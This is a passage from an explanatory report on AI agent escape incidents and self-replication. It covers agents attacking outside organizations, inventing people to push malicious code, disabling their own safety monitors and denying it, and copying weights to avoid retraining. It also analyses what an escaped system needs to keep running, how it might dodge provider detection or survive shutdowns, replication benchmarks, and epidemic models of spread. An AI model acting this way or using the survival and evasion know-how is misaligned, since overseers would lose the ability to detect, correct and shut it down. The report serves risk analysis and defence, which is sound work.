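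Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is not comparable to Anthropic's one incident in 47,000 runs, because AISI counted attempts as well as successes and had deliberately given the agents internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended task.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. One agent left accounts and instructions for others working on the same exercise, and later agents used them, much as the agents at OpenAI had reused their predecessors' key material.

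On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. This was by far the fastest response by anyone running such a test, though the agent had already been active for up to three days.

Organizations do not always learn from each other's failures in time. The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI's announcement, when AISI was still giving its agents open internet access. AISI later acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk of that access quickly enough as models improved.

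### Incidents disclosed since October

In a case from 20 October, Trajectory Labs, a company that studies AI agents, told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to problems that did not exist and never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization that runs a mathematics benchmark, for administrators' credentials and private records. Epoch AI noticed, and a test address it set up received 36,411 requests in three hours. When Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server's address and returned to it.

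These details come from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian site's summary of a report by the security news outlet BleepingComputer. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

OpenAI has more recently disclosed that agents interfered with its monitoring. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that on 3 October an agent that OpenAI had told not to send chat messages also switched off safety alerts to the security team. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but had never run them.

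None of these three agents is known to have reached an outside system. They matter because developers can shut down an agent on their own computers only once they know something is wrong. The two monitoring cases also happened during ordinary coding work, so cybersecurity tests do not explain every incident.

### What weak sandboxes explain

The main dispute is whether these incidents reveal dangerous abilities or careless testing. Misra and Guerrero-Saade, both specialists, blamed lax security and negligence for the Hugging Face attack. McKerchar, who works for the security firm Sophos, similarly says the attack is more a story about containment than about the attacker. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical that AI will escape human control, accept that companies have applied basic controls less well than the two had expected. But they also stress that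 the agents were still pursuing tasks people had given them, that humans could intervene, and that there is little evidence of persistent goals, according to The Indian Express.

OpenAI draws the more alarming conclusion that groups of agents can now break into well-protected production systems. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone publicly connected it with OpenAI.

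How the agents got online is a separate matter from how they entered other organizations, and weak sandboxes explain only the former.

| Incident | Barrier to the internet | Outside organizations entered | Main way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | In place, but agents broke through | Hugging Face, plus a few customer accounts elsewhere | Exposed credentials and newly found flaws |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Missing by mistake | Three | Basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords |
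| Google, May | Missing by mistake | Three | Guessed credentials |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Missing by mistake | One | A software flaw |
| AISI, July | Open on purpose | None known | Attempted deception |

Careless testing is enough to explain how the agents got online in every case except OpenAI's. Once online, they often succeeded against organizations with poor security, which suggests that an escaped system could find plenty of weak targets but is little evidence of how it would do against strong ones. The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that the agents' skills carry over to a more difficult target, because they had to find new flaws there, although exposed passwords also helped them get started.

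When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, the agents' tendency to attack outside the task fell by more than 99%. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers. If it holds up, agents in ordinary use would attack outside their tasks far less often than the incidents suggest, though even a rare failure matters when millions of agents are running.

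### No full escape

None of the disclosed incidents was a full escape. OpenAI's agents broke out, but the AI model behind them kept running on machines that OpenAI could switch off. At Hugging Face, the agents installed a small script that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands. As with a botnet run from a few servers, the script could do little once the agents stopped sending it commands.

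AISI says that no model escaped its sandbox. In the Irregular cases, the models reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open, and nobody has reported that any of them copied itself elsewhere. OpenAI regained control within days, so even the most serious incident was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. Russell used the term more broadly.

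The incidents therefore show that agents can enter several organizations, and that the people running them may take from three days to three months to notice. Survival outside the developer's computers remains untested, because no agent had to find hardware for its model, pay for it or replace copies that somebody had shut down. Even the size of the group that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI, which launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July while the attack was getting under way.

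## What an escaped AI still needs from the organization it left

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran commands on its servers, but the model that chose those commands stayed on OpenAI's servers. Agents that run in the cloud typically use three computers. One holds the weights and runs the model, another runs the scaffolding, and a third executes the model's commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can instead run its scaffolding and commands on the user's machine, while the model runs in a data centre. An agent with a stolen password can act on a new machine, but its model keeps running where it was. To keep operating after its developer shuts it down, the agent would have to move its model and scaffolding elsewhere or find replacements for them.

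### What a working agent consists of

The weights are the hardest part to replace. Rebuilding them would take a training run like the developer's, so an escaping system would have to copy the file. A ten-terabyte file takes a little under three hours to copy at one gigabyte per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, but about three months at ten megabits per second, the speed of a slow home connection. The limit on outgoing data that Redwood Research proposed could therefore work by slowing the copying.

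Some developers also restrict who can access the model's weights. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) states that in May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two users to approve any access. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, while Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no publicly known rule of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems had shown they could persist in this way only in laboratory settings. A system that fails to copy its weights has to find another model to run on.

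Processors with enough memory are easier to get, because a system could rent, buy or hijack them. In 2024, at least some providers rented out servers with eight high-end processors without checking who the customer was. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which describes what evaluators working inside AI companies could check, treats unauthorized access to compute as particularly important because it could let an agent keep itself running without anyone's knowledge. Without processors, the weights are a file that does no harm by itself, though somebody could start them again later.

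Scaffolding is ordinary software and the easiest part to replace. It breaks a goal into smaller tasks, chooses tools for them and repeats the cycle until the work is done. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect escaped AI systems, notes that several ready-made frameworks do this. A model without scaffolding answers one prompt and stops, while one with poor scaffolding can start a long task but may not recover when a step goes wrong.

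An agent's memory is also easy to copy. Short-term memory holds the current session, and databases or text files keep information from earlier ones. A copy of the model without these records would have all its skills but no information about what the agent had been doing, where the other copies were or which passwords still worked. Records can outlast the agents that made them, as the key material in OpenAI's package store did.

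An escaped AI needs credentials, the keys and tokens that let it into other systems. It can copy them instantly, but whoever issued them can cancel them almost as fast. Most credentials that the AI took from its developer will stop working soon after the developer notices the escape, so the AI will have to steal others or open its own accounts. If it can't, it will lose access to its computers the next time it has to log in.

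Finally, an AI system needs people to repair machines, pay for them and authorize their use. If it rents a server, the hosting company's staff replace failed parts without knowing what the server is for. If it bought its own processors, it would need someone to take delivery and plug them in, though it might hire people through a front company. Authorization is harder to get because it often depends on someone's judgement, as when the maintainer in AISI's test refused an agent's code. Without anyone to do these jobs, a system could run until its first serious fault, unpaid bill or identity check. It would also rely on power grids, networks and chip factories, as its developer does.

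### The hardware for one copy

The main obstacle to running a large model is memory. To produce text at a useful speed, the processors have to hold all the model's weights in their own fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, has 80 gigabytes, and a standard server contains eight H100s, for a total of 640 gigabytes.

Suppose a model has 10 trillion *parameters* (the learned numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte. The weights then take up 10 terabytes. At 0.64 terabytes per server, the model needs at least 16 servers. It also needs memory for the text it is working on, so 20 servers, or 160 processors, is more realistic.

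These servers don't need a special network. Each can hold one-twentieth of the model, do its share of the calculation and pass the result to the next. If the result for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) is 32,768 one-byte numbers, a connection of one gigabyte per second can carry about 30,000 tokens per second, or 15,000 if inefficiency halves that. Large models often use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one uses a quarter, each server performs 250 billion operations per token, or 3.75 quadrillion per second. That is roughly a quarter of what eight H100s can do, so the network would be the bottleneck.

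Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might write 5 million tokens a day, or about 58 per second. At 15,000 tokens per second, the 20 servers could support around 260 such agents. The true number would be lower because agents read much more than they write, but even the smallest installation that can hold the model could run a sizeable group of them.

The servers do need to be close together, because each new token has to pass through all 20 in turn before the model can start the next one. If the servers were in different cities and each step took 20 milliseconds, a single agent would get only 2.5 tokens per second. The installation could still serve many agents at once, but each would work slowly. A system scattered over hijacked machines would be harder to find, but much slower to respond to the people hunting it.

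Leading developers rarely disclose the size of their closed models, so it is uncertain whether real models are this large. Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, estimated models' sizes from how many questions about obscure facts they answered correctly, and put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. When Benjamin and Lawrence checked his work, they found that his code had inflated the scores of small models and that about 9% of his questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They regard the gap as a sign that the method is unreliable, and do not claim to have found the true size.

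GPT-4o, an older model, seems to have been smaller still. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* put it at around 200 billion parameters, probably a tenth of the size of GPT-4. The sizes of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are known.

| Model | Parameters | Servers needed at one byte per parameter | Servers needed at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10 trillion | 16 | 8 |
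| GPT-5.5, Li's estimate | 9.7 trillion | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, corrected estimate | 1.5 trillion | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 1.6 trillion | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 1 trillion | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, Epoch AI's estimate | 0.2 trillion | 1 | 1 |

The table counts only the servers needed to hold the weights and excludes working space. Storing each parameter in half a byte saves memory but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

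The largest models of 2026 may have close to the 10 trillion parameters in the example. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos has about that many, judging by the chips it probably runs on. The commenter also notes that Nvidia's newer racks hold 14 or 20 terabytes of memory, so one rack could run a model that needs 20 of the older servers. Running a single copy therefore takes very expensive hardware but not a whole data centre, even on the high estimates.

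### Three ways to go on running

How much an AI system has to replace depends on what it leaves behind. In a rogue internal deployment, it leaves nothing behind. In a full escape, it takes its weights and has to find new hardware. It can also leave its weights behind, copy only its instructions and memory, and run them on a model that it rents or downloads.

| | Rogue internal deployment | Full escape with the weights | Copy of instructions and memory |
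|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Already there | Must copy terabytes | Uses another model, or rents the same one |
| Processors | The developer's | Must find enough to hold the model | One ordinary server, if it rents the model |
| Credentials | The developer's, until it cancels them | Needs new ones | Needs accounts with a host and a model provider |
| Repairs and bills | The developer's staff, unknowingly | The hosts' staff, for a fee | The hosts' staff, sometimes free of charge |
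| Who can end it | The developer, at one site | Every host with a copy | Every host, or the provider of a rented model |

A rogue internal deployment is the easiest kind to start because the developer unknowingly pays for the unauthorized copy's electricity and replaces its broken processors. METR's assessment of four AI companies found in May 2026 that models inside them could start small rogue deployments but would have trouble keeping them hidden, according to 80,000 Hours. But the developer owns everything the copy uses and can cut it all off at once, so such a deployment is very unlikely to last unless it extends beyond the developer's systems.

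After a full escape, no single owner can shut the AI down, but it must do without the money, staff and hardware that the organization provided. It would probably be most vulnerable in the first few days, when it might have only one host and no income. Tests are needed to determine how well current models can find hardware and pay for it.

### Agents that copy only their instructions

The third way is the least familiar and may happen first. The March 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes it using OpenClaw, a free software package for running AI agents that became popular early that year. A few text files with an agent's name, character and instructions, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. Anyone can get the rest of the software, and the agent relies on whichever model it connects to for its reasoning.

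In the essay's example, a woman tells her agent to copy itself to a hosting company, then goes to bed. The agent uses her login to create a server, installs OpenClaw on it, transfers its text files and starts the new copy. There are now two agents with the same character and instructions. This is harmless because she asked for the copy and can delete it. It would be a problem if the agent copied itself, without being asked, to a place she couldn't reach.

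An agent like this, including its notes and history, might take up one megabyte, about a millionth of the size of a one-terabyte weights file. A slow home connection can upload that in around a second, and the upload would not trigger a limit designed to catch stolen weights. Some hosts offer small servers for free. The main expense is using the model, which Bollinger and colleagues estimate at around $75 a day for a very active agent. A less active agent would cost far less to run, and it could also use someone else's account.

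The copy takes few resources to make because it leaves out most of the system, which also limits what survives. If the agent switches to a different model, its skills and most of its habits change, and only the text stays the same. A cautious model might refuse to follow the old instructions. It is therefore doubtful that a misaligned model could preserve itself this way, but the text could preserve a plan that another model might carry out.

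The essay identifies four main ways to shut such agents down. Hosting companies can switch off the agents' servers, model providers can refuse to serve them, financial companies can cut off their money, and security researchers can look for flaws in the software they share. Refusal by model providers is the most promising for now, because in early 2026 only the most advanced models could keep an agent working for long, and few companies offered them. Bollinger and colleagues call this the "inference chokepoint" and consider it the most reliable place to detect an escaped agent.

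According to both sources, cutting off an escaped agent's access to providers would not be simple. So many legitimate programs send requests to the same providers that the agent's requests don't stand out unless their volume or timing is unusual. The agent could also divide a suspicious task into innocent-looking requests, or switch to another provider. To cut it off, the providers would need to recognize the same agent and refuse its requests at about the same time.

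An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own server sends no requests to a provider and gets no bill from one, and no outside company can see what it is doing. It may also refuse fewer unsafe requests. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 repositories of open models that people had modified to remove safety training. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, against 19.2% for the originals. But a model as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro needs two or three servers of eight H100s, so an agent that runs one without a provider faces much of the same hardware problem as in a full escape.

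The essay describes these agents as less dangerous than a model that can steal its own weights, and compares them to computer viruses. It predicts that they will run scams, send spam and use up other people's computing power. It presents the possibility that they could evolve as a greater concern. An agent can change its instructions by adding a line to a file, and the versions best at finding hosts will leave the most copies. A population of these agents could therefore become harder to remove over time, even if no agent planned it.

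### Whether these needs keep an escape local

The main reason to think a localized loss of control stays local is that breaking into a computer doesn't necessarily give an AI somewhere to run. A computer virus can run on almost any machine it infects, but a large AI model can run on very few. It might break into the computers of a hundred offices and still have only one place to run. Defenders would then need to find only that installation to remove the AI itself.

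Every outside supplier is a possible point of failure. Suppose an escaped system depends on five suppliers, including its host and whoever handles its money, and each has a 10% chance of cutting it off in any month. If the system needs all five and the risks are independent, its chance of surviving is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for one month and about 4% for half a year. A supplier could cut it off because of an expired card or a routine fraud check, even if nobody there was looking for escaped AI.

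This second argument is weaker than it appears, because a capable system would keep backup suppliers. If it has two independent suppliers of each kind and replaces any it loses before the next month begins, the chance of losing both suppliers of a given kind in a month is only 1%. The system then has a 95% chance of surviving a month and a 74% chance of surviving six months. Its needs are the same as before, so most of the difference comes from whether it has time to arrange alternatives, which again favours quick action by the defenders.

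An escaped AI also needs less and less from the organization it left. An agent that can download a good open-weight model doesn't have to steal one, although such models still lag behind the best closed ones. Scaffolding is even easier to get, since agents now write this kind of software. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes OpenClaw as largely the product of AI coding tools, and its author doubts that any human is familiar with all of its code. Companies other than those building the most advanced models also have plenty of hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading companies probably use less than half of AI compute, though their share may grow.

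Smaller models are improving too. Models of a given size did considerably better on tests of skills such as programming in April 2026 than in 2023, but Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed Li's finding that open models of a given size were no better at recalling obscure facts. Skills probably matter more for an escaped agent, because it can look up facts online. A model small enough to run on one server may therefore become competent at hacking long before it can recall as many facts as a large model.

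Even so, the most capable models have not become steadily easier to host. The Epoch AI writer did not expect models to keep shrinking as they did after GPT-4, and if the guess about Mythos is right, the largest models of 2026 are far bigger than those of 2024. The hardware needed for a *given* level of ability does fall over time. A system that needs 20 servers when it escapes might have a successor of equal ability that runs on two a few years later, but its opponents would have something better by then.

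The need for hardware is therefore a strong reason to expect a newly escaped frontier model to stay in a few places at first, but it gives little reason to expect less capable agents to stay rare. Payment and permission don't get easier as models shrink, because even an agent that fits on a single server has to persuade, pay or deceive the server's owner.

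## Whether AI systems can copy themselves and pay for their own computing

An AI system *self-replicates* when it sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. METR's November 2024 analysis of *rogue replication* treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

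At about that time, developers began to give autonomous replication less weight in their release rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had listed it as a reason to apply stricter safeguards to a model. The October 2024 version made it only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so the ability to replicate no longer delays a model's release. Meanwhile, models were getting much better at the tasks that replication involves.

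### Four abilities tested separately

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) is a set of 20 evaluations covering four abilities an agent would need to replicate across the internet: obtaining its weights, acquiring money or compute, installing itself on new machines, and keeping its access to them while avoiding human control. AISI tested seven frontier models in closed environments and simulated services such as cloud providers where it could.

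The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, met the benchmark's standard on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest variants. To meet the standard on a task, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which requires a success rate of about 7% per attempt. An escaped system might not get ten attempts, since a hosting company could close its account after the first suspicious one.

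The models were good at renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simple version of the identity check that financial companies require, which involved producing a selfie and a matching fake ID. Some tried to draw the ID from scratch. They also had trouble getting model weights past realistic security and setting up copies that would keep running. AISI expected the identity check to become much easier for models as image generation improved.

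AISI designed the benchmark mainly to show what models cannot do. A model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine the steps. Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability, because a few models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or claimed to have finished work they had never started.

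Scores have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. Both were still better at obtaining money and compute than at installing copies and keeping them running, and AISI thought them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

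The rise may matter more than it looks, because replication requires several successes in a row. An agent with a 5% chance at each of four steps would complete all four about six times in a million attempts. With a 60% chance at each, it would do so 13% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can sometimes retry, but steady progress on separate tasks can make a practically impossible sequence plausible.

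### Breaking in and installing a copy

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the steps together in more than 1,000 runs. Air and colleagues instructed agents to break into a server, copy a model and its scaffolding there, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied themselves. The researchers could access Anthropic's and OpenAI's models only through the companies' services, so those models could not copy their own weights and installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

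| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
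| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The rates that exclude refusals measure ability better. The Qwen models often refused because the task involved unauthorized access, but the researchers could avoid these refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety test.

Breaking into the server was easier than installing a working copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control almost as reliably and usually got the copy running, so most of the progress between the two models was in installation.

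The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada, and it spread from there to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. They then stopped the experiment. In separate tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If each copy had only one attempt, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

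These servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and stored login details where an agent could find them. The researchers gave the agent each server's address and made sure it had processors that could run the model. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle on the open internet to be finding vulnerable servers with suitable processors, a step their experiment did not test.

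### Smaller models on cheaper machines

An AI system could run in many more places if it could use ordinary household devices. In a study at Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded that small models may be only months away from replicating on poorly secured devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes.

Ordinary malware would struggle most with getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters did this on eight of the nine hardware types Zhou and Freeman tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test that left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may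 soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a test in which GLM-5.2 had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model through an isolated network of eight machines. It reached all eight in four of the five runs and seven in the other. When each generation passed on its notes about fixing problems, the share of successful installations rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

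In another experiment, the researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 TV boxes that cost $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. At that speed, one copy would take five months to write what Bollinger and colleagues expect a very active agent to write in a day. A botnet of two million such devices could run about 133,000 copies, but it would have only as much computing power as around 40 H100 processors, or five standard AI servers.

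Together, the two experiments do not show that an AI system can spread through people's homes. GLM-5.2 completed the whole sequence, but it did so on a test network and installed a much smaller model than itself. On the TV boxes, people did the installation. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. This would close part of the gap, but breaking into millions of real devices is harder than succeeding in a simplified test.

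The researchers quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* expect a self-replicating AI system to take days to double its numbers, whereas each copy in Palisade's experiment took 30 to 60 minutes. But the system would be hard to remove because there would be no central place to switch it off. The researchers urge people to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". Their presence would be lasting but bounded, made up of a great many slow and fairly weak copies.

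### Copies under threat of shutdown

Making a copy does not necessarily help an AI system survive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes tests of 21 model variants, all from mid-2025 or earlier. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of computers and had to keep that service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. Adding more copies to the same group helped only briefly, because the process shut those down too. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate group, which the process would not shut down.

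Eighteen of the 21 variants launched new copies in at least some runs, but only seven set up a separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of its runs. Mistral Small 3.1 launched copies in every run but never escaped the shutdowns. Gemini 2.5 Flash had more than three copies going in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%. A system that makes many copies but usually fails to escape would be easy to notice, and the extra copies would not make it harder to remove.

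The agents' task was to keep a service running. They had no instruction to copy themselves, but starting more copies is an ordinary way to keep a service running, so their behaviour is weak evidence that they wanted to survive. It shows that an AI system could copy itself just to complete its task. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours similarly suggests that a model might start an unauthorized copy inside an AI company because developers train models to be very aggressive about solving problems.

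Other evidence on whether models would try to replicate is mixed. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the conditions, compared with 0.5% in a control group. An AI system may therefore try to escape in particular circumstances even if it shows no general tendency to.

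### Surviving against people

Nobody in these experiments was trying to find and remove the copies. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, said Palisade had tested its agents in environments "like soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expected the results to look far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He thought sending 100 gigabytes across the network for every new copy would almost certainly attract attention.

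Air and colleagues are less optimistic about detection. Large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and the agents used several methods to move the files. In some runs, the agents downloaded the same model from Hugging Face instead of sending the weights from the first server. The researchers also cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A system that needs an hour per copy could make many copies in that time.

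O'Reilly's objection is strong for ordinary office networks, where few people have a reason to move such large files. But few computers on those networks could run the model. An AI system that needs powerful processors would probably look for machines in data centres full of AI processors, where the transfer would look much more normal. A closed model would still have to get its weights out of the developer's systems first, so the objection is stronger for closed models than for models that anyone can download.

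Detection can also be much faster than the median. In July, Hugging Face cut off the agents two days after they first ran commands on its systems. None of the replication tests included defenders who learned from an attack and responded to it. The process in the Shanghai experiment never searched for the new group of copies, which a human administrator would have done.

A replication test usually ends when the new copy first answers a request, but a real copy would have to stay online for days or months while defenders learned how to find it. Success rates in a prepared environment are therefore weak evidence of whether a copy would survive. To estimate that, researchers would need to know the reproduction number, which is how many new copies each copy makes, on average, before someone removes it.

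### Paying for compute

An AI system could avoid some of these dangers by renting computers instead of breaking into them, since there would be no break-in for the owner to discover. It would then need an income. Air and colleagues put the price of renting a server that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. One successful scam could pay for weeks of server rental.

A frontier model would be far more expensive to start. At the $5 to $8 an hour that Air and colleagues give for two H100s, the 160 processors in the earlier example of a 10-trillion-parameter model would cost about $9,600 to $15,400 a day. If they really supported 260 agents, each agent would cost about $37 to $59 a day, not much more than for the small model. But the system would need to have the whole amount before it could run even one agent. Money is therefore a serious obstacle immediately after an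 escape, but a much smaller one for a system that is already earning.

Zhou and Freeman mention scamming people for computing credits as one way AI systems might replicate. Measurements so far offer only limited support for this. The models tested in RepliBench got some money out of simulated people, who may be easier to deceive than real ones, but could not pass the identity check required for ordinary banking. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks, and AISI found that models could already handle it. But no agent in these experiments earned real money and used it to pay for its own computers.

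An AI system could steal computing instead of renting it. Stealing costs nothing, but it only works while the machine's owner doesn't notice. A system could also combine the two, for example by running on hijacked machines until it could afford to rent.

### Which steps AI systems have completed

By the end of 2026, AI systems had completed most of the technical steps of replication in at least one experiment. There is much less evidence that they can complete the steps that depend on real markets or on people who resist.

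| Step | What AI systems have done | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Take their own weights | Open-weight models copied their own files from servers they already controlled | Getting a closed model's weights past its developer's real security |
| Break into another computer | Succeeded in tests and against real organizations | Doing so regularly against well-defended targets |
| Start a working copy | Succeeded on several kinds of prepared hardware | Finding suitable hardware on the open internet |
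| Have the copy make more copies | Completed a chain of three on prepared servers | Sustaining the process for longer |
| Pay for computing | Rented servers and obtained money in simulations | Earning real money and paying a host with it |
| Survive attempts at removal | Sometimes escaped a simple automated shutdown | Surviving people who search for the copies |

The last two steps are also the hardest to test safely. An agent would have to deceive real people and evade real defenders to prove it could do both, and a successful experiment might be impossible to stop. Researchers will therefore probably have to judge these abilities from simulations and accidents, and could underestimate them until an AI system has already escaped.

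## Epidemic models and the threshold for spread

Epidemiologists study disease outbreaks with models that use the reproduction number, and computer scientists have long applied the same models to computer viruses and worms. For an escaped AI system, the models show when its copies would die out and when they would spread. They also allow for the copies to persist without taking over every computer they could run on.

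### The reproduction number

Suppose each copy of an escaped system makes working copies of itself at an average rate of *β* per day, and defenders remove copies at an average rate of *δ* per day. A copy then lasts 1/*δ* days on average, so the number of copies it makes in its lifetime is

*R* = *β*/*δ*.

A copy that makes a new one every 10 days and survives for 8 days has an *R* of 0.8. In this model, unlike the earlier race between breach and removal, defenders can remove one copy while the others keep running.

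When *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out. The first copy makes *R* copies on average, those make *R*² between them, and so on. The average total, including the first copy, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*), or 5 copies at *R* = 0.8 and 20 at *R* = 0.95. Small delays can therefore make an outbreak much larger when *R* is close to 1. If each copy in the example survives a day and a half longer, *R* rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and the outbreak becomes four times as large.

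Air and colleagues give figures of one hour to make each copy and 10 days to detection, so one copy would have time for 240 installations. *R* would be far below 240 because the copy would run out of suitable servers. But it would need to find only one suitable server every 10 days for *R* to reach 1.

Above 1, an outbreak can still die out early by chance. Let *q* be the probability that an outbreak starting from one copy dies out, and assume that copying and removal happen at random with constant rates. The next event is a removal with probability 1/(1 + *R*), which ends the outbreak. Otherwise it is a copying, and then the lines of both copies have to die out, which has probability *q*². This gives

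*q* = (1 + *Rq*²)/(1 + *R*),

and for *R* above 1 the relevant solution is *q* = 1/*R*. At *R* = 1.25, four out of five outbreaks that start from a single copy die out without ever becoming large. If the system starts with 10 separate copies, all 10 lines have to fail, and the chance of that is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### A bounded state that lasts

An outbreak that survives its early days cannot grow forever, because it runs out of computers to infect. What happens next depends on whether a cleaned computer can be infected again.

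It can in the *susceptible–infected–susceptible* (SIS) model. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable computers that host a copy. Copies can spread only to the remaining share, 1 − *i*, so new infections occur at the rate *βi*(1 − *i*) while defenders remove copies at the rate *δi*. The two rates are equal when

*i* = 1 − 1/*R*.

Here, *R* is the number of copies that one copy would make if all other vulnerable computers were uninfected. At *R* = 1.25, the infected share settles at 20%.

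This state is stable in the sense defined at the start. If defenders remove half the copies, the infected share drops to 10%. Each remaining copy then finds more uninfected computers and makes 1.125 new copies on average, so the population grows back. If chance pushes the share up to 30%, each copy makes only 0.875 new ones and the population shrinks. Recovery can be slow. If copies last 10 days on average, a population cut in half needs about three months to get back to 90% of its former size.

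An *R* above 1 therefore does not mean that the system ends up on every computer. The 20% is a share of *vulnerable* computers, so if only one computer in a thousand is vulnerable, it amounts to 0.02% of all computers.

The bounded state is metastable. In any finite network, chance eventually eliminates the infection, as Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) point out in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*. But the time this takes grows exponentially with a power of the network's size, so in a large network the infection could outlast any period that people care about.

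If every cleaned computer instead becomes immune, for example because its owner installs a patch, the outbreak eventually ends. Epidemiologists call this the *susceptible–infected–recovered* (SIR) model. At *R* = 1.25, the outbreak infects about 37% of the vulnerable computers in total before it ends.

| *R* | Chance that an outbreak from one copy dies out early | Share infected in the long run, if reinfection is possible | Share ever infected, if cleaned computers are immune |
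|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | 20% | 37% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 99% |

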